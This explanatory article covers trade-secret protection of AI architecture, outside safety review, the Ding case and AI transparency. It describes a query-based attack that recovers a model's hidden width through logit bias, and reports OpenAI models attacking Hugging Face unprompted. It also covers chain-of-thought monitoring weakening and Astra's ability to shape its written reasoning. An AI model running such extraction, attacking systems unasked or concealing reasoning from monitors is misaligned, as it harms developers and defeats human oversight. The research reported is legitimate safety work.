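# Confidential AI Architecture: Staff Duties, Trade-Secret Law and Outside Safety Review

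## What AI architecture information is and how the law protects it

AI architecture information means the technical facts about how a developer builds and runs an AI system: the design and size of its network, its training data and methods, its code, and the chips and supporting software. The companies that train the most capable models publish little of this. They rely on trade-secret law, which lets an owner sue people who take or leak valuable secrets, and on contracts with the people who need those secrets to do their jobs. American law matters most here because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are American companies.

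Manufacturers have guarded their processes in the same way for well over a century. With AI, secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system is safe, because they may need some of the same facts a competitor would want.

### The layers of an AI system

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Engineers design the network by choosing how its parts connect and how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, it contains. Training then sets those numbers. A program running on thousands of chips shows the network a very large amount of text, repeatedly measuring how wrong its predictions are and shifting each number slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers are called the weights. Before customers use the model, the developer usually trains it further to behave as an assistant and writes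 a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model processes along with each user's request and that the user normally does not see.

| Layer | What it contains | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Network design and parameter count | How the parts connect, and how many numbers training must set | A design that works at scale, and a fair idea of what the model costs to run |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Together with the code, the finished model, with no training bill |
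| Training data and methods | Selected datasets, their mix and order, and settings for each stage | Similar results with fewer failed runs |
| Source code | Programs that train, test and serve the model | Months of engineering, including fixes for faults the rival has not yet met |
| System prompts | Hidden instructions on the model's role, rules and limits | A cheap imitation of the product, and hints on getting round its limits |
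| Chips and cluster software | Custom processors, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine | Cheaper training with fewer breakdowns |

The lawyers Gatto and Walter, in *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?*, count most of these layers as possible trade secrets. Their rule of thumb is that anything users see in the product is probably not secret, but its internal workings may be.

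Some layers leak more easily than others. An engineer can reveal a parameter count in conversation, while the weights are a file far too large to memorize. Most of the money spent on development also goes into the weights. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) gives a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### What counts as a trade secret

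In 2016, Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which gave trade-secret owners a right to sue in federal court in addition to their rights under existing state laws. Trade secrets are defined in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, in any form, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

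Thirty engineers at one company might know its recipe for training a model. The recipe specifies which data the model sees and in what order, the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the model's numbers) at every stage, and what to do when a run goes wrong. This kind of information can be a trade secret, since the legal definition covers methods, techniques and processes, written down or not.

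When 30 people know a secret, the number matters less than how the company treats them. In Kewanee Oil v. Bicron (1974), a company called Harshaw had spent more than $1 million learning to grow 17-inch crystals for radiation detectors. Several employees, all of whom had signed confidentiality agreements, left for a new competitor, which grew a crystal of the same size within about eight months. The Supreme Court accepted that an owner can share a secret with the employees who need it and still have a secret.

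Trade-secret law requires a company to take reasonable measures to keep its information secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to give each employee access only to what the job requires, to define secrets clearly in signed agreements, and to check logs and recover devices when someone leaves. If the company keeps the recipe in a restricted folder and all 30 have signed, it has a good case that it took reasonable measures. It would not have a good case if the recipe sat on a page open to every visitor and temporary worker.

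A trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner gives it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes Trinidad v. OpenAI, in which a woman claimed that AI "protocols and frameworks" she had developed by talking to ChatGPT were trade secrets. A federal court dismissed the claim in January 2026. She had given the material to OpenAI, which had no obligation to protect it.

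The economic-value test for a trade secret depends on what competitors know. Until 2016 the federal definition was based on what the public knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with other people who could profit from the information. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), attributes the change to a wish to match the model law that most states follow. The change matters for the recipe. Few members of the public can set a learning rate, but if every competing laboratory does it the same way, that part of the recipe is not secret.

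A recipe made entirely of published techniques may still qualify as a trade secret when taken as a whole. Gatto and Walter cite United States v. Nosal (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that a secret combination of well-known elements can be a trade secret. Records of failed attempts are less certain to qualify. Foley Hoag points to Zirvi v. Flatley, a 2020 New York decision in which the judge found it hard to see what independent value unsuccessful efforts could have. That could be a problem for AI developers, because a list of what did not work may be the part of the recipe that saves a rival the most money.

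The last element is whether a rival could readily discover the recipe. Someone who queries the finished model sees its answers but not the learning rate used to train it, so the recipe very likely meets this test. It is harder to show that a system prompt meets it if users can get the chatbot to reveal the prompt in an afternoon.

An owner who goes to court must also identify the secret precisely. According to Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly February 2026* (2026), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over 34 software modules because the plaintiff had explained only what each module did. The judges compared this to reporting the theft of a secret apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. xAI had the same problem in March 2026, as Foley Hoag recounts, when it tried to block a Californian law on training-data summaries. The judge agreed that datasets could be trade secrets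 in principle, but xAI had spoken only in general terms, without naming a dataset or cleaning method that set it apart from its competitors. Courts disagree on how early the owner must be specific. The federal appeals court for California lets DTSA plaintiffs begin gathering evidence first, while the one for Virginia and neighbouring states expects the details in the complaint.

### Misappropriation, and the lawful ways to learn a secret

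Misappropriation means wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery, deception, electronic espionage or a breach of a duty of secrecy. A person who received the secret properly, under a duty to keep it confidential, also misappropriates it by disclosing or using it without consent.

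An engineer does nothing wrong by reading the recipe at work, but if she later types it out from memory for a new employer, she discloses a secret she had a duty to keep. Whether the new employer is also liable depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know.

The owner can ask for an injunction and damages, and a court may add up to twice the damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. The court may not bar an employee from taking a new job, and any conditions it sets on that job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what she knows. Theft of trade secrets can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

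Congress expressly excluded independent derivation and reverse engineering from improper means. Independent derivation is working something out for oneself, and reverse engineering is working backwards from a finished product to how it was made. If a rival's staff reach the same recipe through their own experiments, they may use, sell or publish it, and publication would end the secret for everybody.

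The reason is the bargain behind patents. An inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works, and in return may exclude everyone, including people who invent the same thing independently, for a limited time. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and can keep the secret for ever. If that owner could also exclude independent inventors, few people would accept the patent bargain. In *Kewanee* the U.S. Supreme Court called patent law a barrier and trade-secret law a sieve, and thought the sieve's leaks tolerable partly because most discoveries come to more than one person at about the same time. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), the Court struck down a Florida law that forbade boatbuilders to copy an unpatented hull by taking a mould from it. The justices reasoned that taking apart products on open sale often leads to advances, and that the threat of it pushes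 inventors towards work good enough to patent.

However, Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Reinforces That Neither Lack Of Novelty Nor Ability To Reverse Engineer Are Defenses* (2012) reports that an appeals court ruled, in a dispute between AvidAir and Rolls-Royce, that a company that takes a secret unlawfully cannot escape liability by showing that it could have reverse engineered it.

For AI, the contested case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce the answers of another. A company can do this to a competitor's model using only a paid account and a very large number of queries. Tishler regards it as an open question whether this counts as reverse engineering. The distiller studied a product that its owner put on sale, but the terms of service usually forbid distillation, and the owner chose to sell answers precisely so as not to release the model. The nearest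 precedent is an insurance case, Compulife v. Newman (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public website. The appeals court held that harvesting on that scale could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. Gatto and Walter expect courts to decide such cases on their facts, including how hard the owner tried to prevent the extraction.

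The exclusion also protects people who are not competitors. For example, a safety researcher who lawfully queries a model and infers something about its design has not misappropriated anything, although doing so may still breach the terms of service.

### Why patents and copyright fit badly

A patent would stop others from using an invention they developed independently, which trade-secret law cannot do. But patent offices publish applications, typically within 18 months in the United States, and publication destroys the secret. Gatto and Walter add that examiners and judges often treat AI methods as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent, and that an invention needs a human inventor. A developer who patents a training method would also have trouble discovering that a rival was secretly using it.

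Copyright protects the text of source code but not functional matter such as a network design or a training method, so a competitor may write new code that does the same thing. It also does not cover material that an AI tool produced without human authorship. Weights seem a poor fit for copyright for a related reason, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person.

The majority in Kewanee thought it very unlikely that an inventor with a patentable invention would keep it secret instead of patenting it. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not with that prediction. He thought trade-secret protection, which has no time limit, would clearly attract an inventor who planned to use the invention in-house. Frontier AI developers use their training methods in-house, and their conduct looks closer to what Marshall expected.

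### Confidential information under a contract

An employee's duty of confidentiality usually covers much more than trade secrets. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, describes the prevailing rule that the parties to a contract can make virtually any information confidential by agreeing that it is. Courts expect some connection with a legitimate business interest, but they review confidentiality agreements less strictly than non-competes, which forbid a person to work for a rival. More than half of American workers have signed a confidentiality agreement, including engineers at xAI.

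*Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (ProMarket, 2024) summarizes a study by the legal scholars Camilla Hrdy and Christopher Seaman of 446 confidentiality agreements from federal trade-secret lawsuits of 2016 and 2017. It shows how broad these agreements can be. About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was already public or generally known in the industry, 88% prohibited use as well as disclosure, and over 90% had no time limit. Agreements that surface in litigation may not be typical, though employers were prepared to go to court with these.

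The contract makes almost all of the company's trade secrets confidential, along with much information that is not a trade secret.

- Where the circles overlap are the training recipe, the weights and most of the source code. An employee who leaks these breaks a contract and commits misappropriation.
- In the rest of the large circle are facts that only the contract covers. A quarrel among managers over whether to delay a launch probably belongs here, and so does a parameter count that newspapers have already printed, if the contract has no exclusion for public facts.
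- A thin edge of the small circle sticks out, because trade-secret law also binds a thief who never signed anything.
- Outside both is the engineer's general skill, such as knowing how to tell from a chart of errors that a training run is about to fail.

That last boundary is the least clear. Hrdy (2019), in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, explains that courts in all fifty states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. Yet the law also encourages employers to share secrets with staff, who learn from them. After an engineer has worked with the recipe for three years, it is hard to separate the company's secret from her own skill. Hrdy finds that many courts don't try to, and ask only whether outsiders already knew the information. A court is more likely to protect a piece of know-how if a contract names it specifically.

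Courts in several states, including California, have struck down some of the broadest agreements. Hrdy and Seaman (2024) propose going further, by treating any agreement that covers more than trade secrets as unenforceable unless the employer justifies it. That is not the law, so an employee deciding whether to speak still has to consider the contract as written. For safety, these agreements are a more serious restraint than trade-secret law, because news of a botched test or an ignored warning may be confidential even if it has no value to a competitor.

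### The federal immunity for reports to officials and lawyers

Congress put one important exception into the DTSA. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret if all of these conditions hold:

- the disclosure is in confidence;
- it goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney;
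- its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers a document that a person files under seal in a lawsuit. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under seal, even if her suspicion was wrong. The immunity covers only the disclosure, so if she broke into a colleague's account to get the file, she remains liable for the break-in. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes the first successful use of the provision, by a dismissed manager who had passed company secrets to her lawyer.

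Employers must include notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document on reporting. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, and "employee" includes contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves the notice out can still recover ordinary damages, but it cannot recover from that employee the extra damages or legal fees that a court can award for wilful and malicious misappropriation. If a court put the loss from such misappropriation at $10 million, an employer that gave notice could recover up to $30 million plus fees, while one that didn't could recover at most $10 million. The penalty is modest and applies only if there is a lawsuit.

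The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists, independent safety researchers or, on its wording, European Union officials. The Senate Judiciary Committee did note that the DTSA should not restrict the First Amendment rights of the press. It relied on Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected the broadcast of a recording that someone else had made illegally. That principle helps a newspaper that publishes a leak, but it gives no immunity to the engineer who supplied it.

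The immunity also does not cover dangers that break no law. An engineer may believe that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or that the company has cut its testing short. Unless a statute, regulation or other legal duty forbids what the company is doing, she has no violation to report. New laws that impose safety duties therefore widen the immunity without changing its text, because they create more violations that a person can suspect.

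The protection also has a possible gap for contract claims. The section protects against liability under trade-secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract over information that was confidential but never a trade secret.

### The people who hold the secrets

A developer's affiliates, meaning everyone who owes it a duty of confidence, have access to different information. Employees learn the most, though often only about their own part of the system. Former employees remain bound by their duties, commonly with no end date. Contractors may work on code or data for several developers in turn. Suppliers of chips and computing learn about hardware and scale, and investors learn about plans and costs. Outside testers may get access to an unreleased model, under terms that can also determine what they may publish. The immunity covers any individual among them, but the developer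 has to give the notice only to employees, contractors and consultants.

Regulators differ from this group because their access comes from legislation. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to prepare technical documentation that the public does not see. Each of these arrangements lets someone see confidential information but limits what they can pass on, which partly solves the problem of keeping a developer's secrets while an outsider checks whether the system is safe.

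## GPT-4 and later models: what developers withhold and what outsiders can work out

### What OpenAI left out in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out nearly everything an engineer would need to rebuild the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the network design behind most language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. The report gives no further details of the architecture, including the model's size, or of the hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation), dataset construction or training method. In one sentence, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those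 concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI still published results that depended on facts it withheld. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it had predicted the model's final error rate by training much smaller models in the same way and fitting a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the compute a model used, L is its error, and a, b and c are constants. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. Anyone who knew C for GPT-4 could have estimated what the training cost. But the published chart set GPT-4's compute to 1 and plotted the other models as fractions of it, so readers could see that the method worked without learning how much compute GPT-4 used.

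### What developers publish now

Three years later, OpenAI was publishing much more about how its models behave and, if anything, less about how it builds them. Developers now usually publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers dozens of evaluations, some by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Its section on data and training has three short paragraphs, and the third only explains the comparison figures for earlier models. OpenAI writes that it used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and trained the model through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. It does not give the network design, parameter count or amount of compute.

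The best comparison across companies is an annual index that academics at Stanford and other universities compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The models assessed date from the first half of 2025 and include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Four of the points are for information about the model itself: basic properties such as size and architecture, a detailed description of the architecture, any other models it derives from, and the time and compute it needs to answer. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists OpenAI and Google among six companies that earned none of the four.

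Anthropic is not on that list, so it earned at least one point. But like OpenAI and xAI, it got no more than 3 of the 34 points for data, compute, training methods and other inputs. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and some things OpenAI did not. The leading companies differ little in how much they disclose about architecture.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and stricter versions of several others. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are firmer evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so near-complete disclosure is possible, at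 least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

A developer that releases its weights also has to reveal the network design, because nobody could run the weights without it. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, describes one such model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, from July 2026. Anyone can confirm that it has 22 blocks (layers of the network) and sends each token through all of them twice. Its developers also reported that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation, and that a way of halving its working memory made it perform worse. A closed developer would be especially keen to keep failed experiments like these from a rival.

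Publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data, compute or use. This is why DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies with influential open-weight models, scored only 32 and 26 on the index.

### Measuring a hidden design through a public interface

A company can leave a number out of its documents and still reveal it through its product. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues measured one withheld feature of OpenAI's models. They did this by sending ordinary queries to OpenAI's API, the interface that paying customers' programs use to access a model. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, and OpenAI gave permission beforehand.

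The feature was the model's width, or hidden dimension, written h. At each step, a language model holds its intermediate result as a list of h numbers. Its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Because fixed formulas produce the long list of scores from a much shorter list, the scores follow a pattern.

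A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens has two hidden numbers, x and y. Its last layer might compute the four scores as x, y, x + y and 2x − y.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers (invisible to the customer) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider who sees only the right-hand column can notice that the third row is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because any pair of hidden numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Lists of four numbers could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the width is 2.

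The rank of a table of scores is the number of independent ways the scores can vary. If W is the table of fixed formulas and H is the table of hidden numbers for many prompts, the scores form the product Q = W × H. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, the model's width. With at least h sufficiently varied prompts, the rank equals h unless the model leaves part of its width unused.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact mixture of the others. The team instead calculated how strongly the scores varied in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation dropped to almost nothing. They first tried this on six open models whose widths they could look up. For five of them, the result was within one of the published width. For GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, they got 757, then checked and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

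OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature known as logit bias. The team boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fifth token used as a reference, and corrected for the boost. They could rebuild the full list of scores by repeating this across the vocabulary. The table shows what they found for five OpenAI models in early 2024.

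| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It let the team publish the three for retired models and asked them to withhold the other two. The researchers deleted the extracted weights. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM 2 had the same weakness, both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense, preventing customers from using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues also tested a decoy, adding dummy dimensions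 to the last layer of GPT-2 Small to make it look 1,024 wide.

This is far from copying a model. In the smallest LLaMA, the last layer would hold about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of roughly 7 billion parameters, or under 2%. Even that layer comes out scrambled by an unknown h-by-h table of numbers. The width is a clue to the total size, since wider models tend to be larger, but the number of layers stays hidden. The team saw no obvious way to reach the layers further in, where the calculations are no longer simple sums.

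Other researchers have extracted isolated parts of models too. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions the extraction of prompts and of the procedure a model uses to pick each next token from its scores. A rival that wanted the model's abilities would learn more by distillation.

### Whether a fact that outsiders can infer is still secret

Before 2024, a competitor who wanted to know ada's width would first have had to invent the attack. That took expert work, but it was not beyond a capable rival, since another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time. Once the method was public, anyone who could follow the paper could work out a model's width from any API that still had the weakness. Doing this for ada cost $1, so its width then seemed too easy to reverse engineer to be a trade secret. Fixes have since made the attack harder, so a newer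 model's width may be a secret even though an older one's was not.

It is less clear whether the two unpublished widths are trade secrets. OpenAI asked the researchers to withhold them, which would help it in court, though a signed agreement would help more. OpenAI would also have to show that the widths were valuable to a competitor, and that value probably fades quickly. It agreed to publish three other widths because it no longer offered those models.

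Whether such an attack is lawful may also depend on permission. The team needed up to 40 million queries to find the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model, close to the 43 million insurance quotes in Compulife v. Newman, where an appeals court held that harvesting on such a scale could be improper. A rival that ran the same attack without permission, in breach of the terms of service, could not be sure that a court would call it lawful reverse engineering.

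While the weakness existed, anyone could have checked a developer's statement about a model's width without the developer's cooperation. The fixes that hide the width from rivals also prevent outside reviewers from doing this.

### Does secrecy make AI safer?

OpenAI did not explain its safety argument in the 2023 passage, but a good one is that someone with a full recipe and enough chips could train an equally capable model and leave out the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. This matters more now than it did in 2023. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

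States are the most capable of stealing model weights, and OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra's weights. A government that failed to steal the weights could still use the recipe, and publishing the recipe would let that government get it without spying.

Publication could also speed up the race between companies. Raschka describes a September 2026 paper in which one design change cuts the compute needed to reach a given error by an estimated 7 to 18%. If the leading developer publishes such improvements, it cannot make them secret again, and its rivals catch up sooner, which leaves it less time for testing.

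The reply comes from computer security, where "security by obscurity" is a criticism. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key. Designs leak, because staff leave and opponents study captured equipment, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. An open design also gets scrutiny from outsiders. Carlini and colleagues defended publication on similar grounds, arguing that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it and that attackers were likely to find it too. OpenAI and Google had kept their designs secret, but the weakness remained until outsiders reported it to them.

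Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even when everything but its key is public, applies to only some of what AI developers withhold. It applies best to safeguards, since a filter for dangerous requests is poor if it works only while attackers don't know how it works. It applies less well to training recipes, because publishing one helps people build the dangerous system itself, while publishing a good cipher doesn't help an attacker. Weights must stay secret like a key, but a company can't make a stolen copy useless by issuing new ones.

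Some architectural facts also help outsiders judge a model but are of little use for building one. The safety argument therefore supports keeping weights and detailed recipes secret, but not everything on OpenAI's 2023 list of withheld details.

Competition is the simpler explanation for much of the rest. Wan and colleagues found that the compute provider's name was the only indicator about a model's inputs that a large majority of companies met. Many companies did not adequately disclose how they pay the people who produce training data, information that would not help a hacker or a foreign government. The researchers suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

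### Readable reasoning and the Astra reports

How much a model computes before it writes anything down depends on its architecture and bears directly on safety. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers and then produces the next token. A current frontier model probably has around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Hard problems need more steps than that, so since 2024 developers have trained models to write intermediate results as text, called a chain of thought, which then serves as further input.

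Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, works out that their product is 25, and goes on to 3 and 7. OpenAI hides most of this text from customers, but its staff can read it, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating or sabotage.

A model's chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside it, but it has proved useful. Hashim (2026) recalls in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI caught misbehaviour during training by reading it. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety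 experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

A looped transformer, or one with "recurrent depth", runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Nanbeige runs 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps of computation while storing the weights for only 22. The first pass produces a long list of numbers that feeds into the second, and researchers cannot yet reliably read it. The more a model can work out in such passes, the less it needs to write down. Two passes are not alarming in themselves, because an ordinary model with 44 layers also takes 44 unreadable steps per token. The danger comes from the total depth, which a developer can increase by adding loops without storing more weights. Ouro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps.

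On 1 September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its model Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

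OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered in a post on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that monitoring chains of thought was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture, and he promised more details of Astra's design later. He neither confirmed nor denied the use of loops, and when Hashim's publication asked for more, OpenAI referred it to his post.

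Kahn nevertheless treats it as a fact that Astra uses the technique. Raschka, more cautiously, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks.

The statement offers some reassurance. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's depth in 2023, so outsiders have a ratio without knowing either model's depth, just as the compute chart gives them a ratio without the underlying figures.

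OpenAI confirmed in its 3 September system card that Astra is harder to monitor, whatever the cause. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. This is mostly because Astra writes shorter chains that often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In another test, OpenAI told models to shape their reasoning in arbitrary ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 16.1%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could more easily hide something in it. Astra can also solve many more problems without any written reasoning.

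OpenAI is still investigating the increase in control, but says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause it. According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the wider fall in monitorability to models becoming more capable, not to their architecture. That is plausible, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer corrections to write down. OpenAI can also compare versions of its models that nobody else has seen.

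However, greater depth should also let a model do more without writing, and outsiders cannot use the published results to tell the two explanations apart. They would need to know how many layers each token passes through in Astra and in GPT-5.6 Sol, counting repeats. If Astra does use loops, they would also need results from a similar model trained without them. The layer counts would probably be of modest use to a competitor, since researchers have already published several looped designs, along with test results.

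## United States v. Ding: Google's AI infrastructure files in a criminal court

In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents to a personal account while arranging a second career in China. The most sensitive described the machines Google uses to train its models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August, so descriptions of Ding as the first person convicted of AI espionage are out of date. The theft convictions stand, and he is appealing.

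### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to write software that helps GPUs, the chips most companies use for AI, work efficiently in its data centers. The job gave him authorized access to the designs of the hardware and of the software that runs it. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded files to his own Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. To make them, he copied material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs. Google logged file transfers, but one of its security managers testified that cutting and pasting had removed the information that identified the material as Google's (Law360, *USA v. Ding*).

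Google discovered these uploads on 29 December 2023, more than 19 months after the first. Earlier that month, it had noticed a later batch, and Ding had signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his network history after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

Sources give very different figures for how much Ding took. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 unique files, and the superseding indictment more than 1,000. Both cover the same account and dates, so investigators had probably identified more files by the second. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, the total at trial was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.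 The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably covers only those 105 documents, at about 20 pages each. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions 14,000 files, almost certainly a mistake for pages.

### What the files describe

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers. One chip would take far too long, so a developer divides the work among thousands of chips. After each step, the chips exchange results to adjust the model's numbers together. A slow connection or a badly scheduled job leaves expensive hardware idle.

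Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Its TensorCore does most of the calculation, and its SparseCore (or BarnaCore) speeds up sparse computation, in which only a few entries of a very large table matter. A memory interface supplies the chip with data, and the inter-chip interconnect carries results to other TPUs. Google buys its GPUs from another company but designs the machines that hold them and the system that connects them.

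The SmartNIC is a network card that takes over data traffic from a server's main processor. Google's version has a proprietary chip component that moves large amounts of data with little delay. The Cluster Management System, which the indictment calls the "brain" of the data center, manages all this hardware by prioritizing jobs and assigning them to machines.

| Category | What the documents cover | What it contributes to training |
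|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets and internal specifications for the TPU's four main parts | How each chip calculates, uses memory and reaches its neighbors |
| 2 | Design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems | How to build thousands of chips into one supercomputer |
| 3 | Design of the TPU software | Communication between chips, and the allocation of groups of chips to jobs |
| 4 | Design and performance of GPU machines and systems | How to do the same with chips bought from a supplier |
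| 5 | Design of the GPU software | Communication and allocation on the GPU side |
| 6 | Specifications for the SmartNIC's chip component | Fast data transfer across a large network |
| 7 | Design of the SmartNIC's software | Control of that traffic |

The first indictment charged theft of the cluster management software separately. The second places software that allocates chips to jobs under categories 3 and 5. None of the seven categories covers a model's weights or training recipe.

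Google's customers used TPUs through its cloud service, so a rival could not buy one and reverse engineer it, as the boatbuilders in Bonito Boats could with a hull. A rival that rented a TPU could learn how fast it ran, but not how Google had designed it.

### Were the documents trade secrets?

Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed the legal definition, which requires reasonable secrecy measures and value that comes from secrecy.

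The indictment lists many precautions. Google restricted access to some floors by badge, required two-factor logins, and was alerted automatically when someone badged in at one place and logged in from another. Every employee agreed to hold Google's confidential information "in strict confidence" and to keep no copies after leaving. The indictment also alleges that only staff whose work related to these trade secrets could see them.

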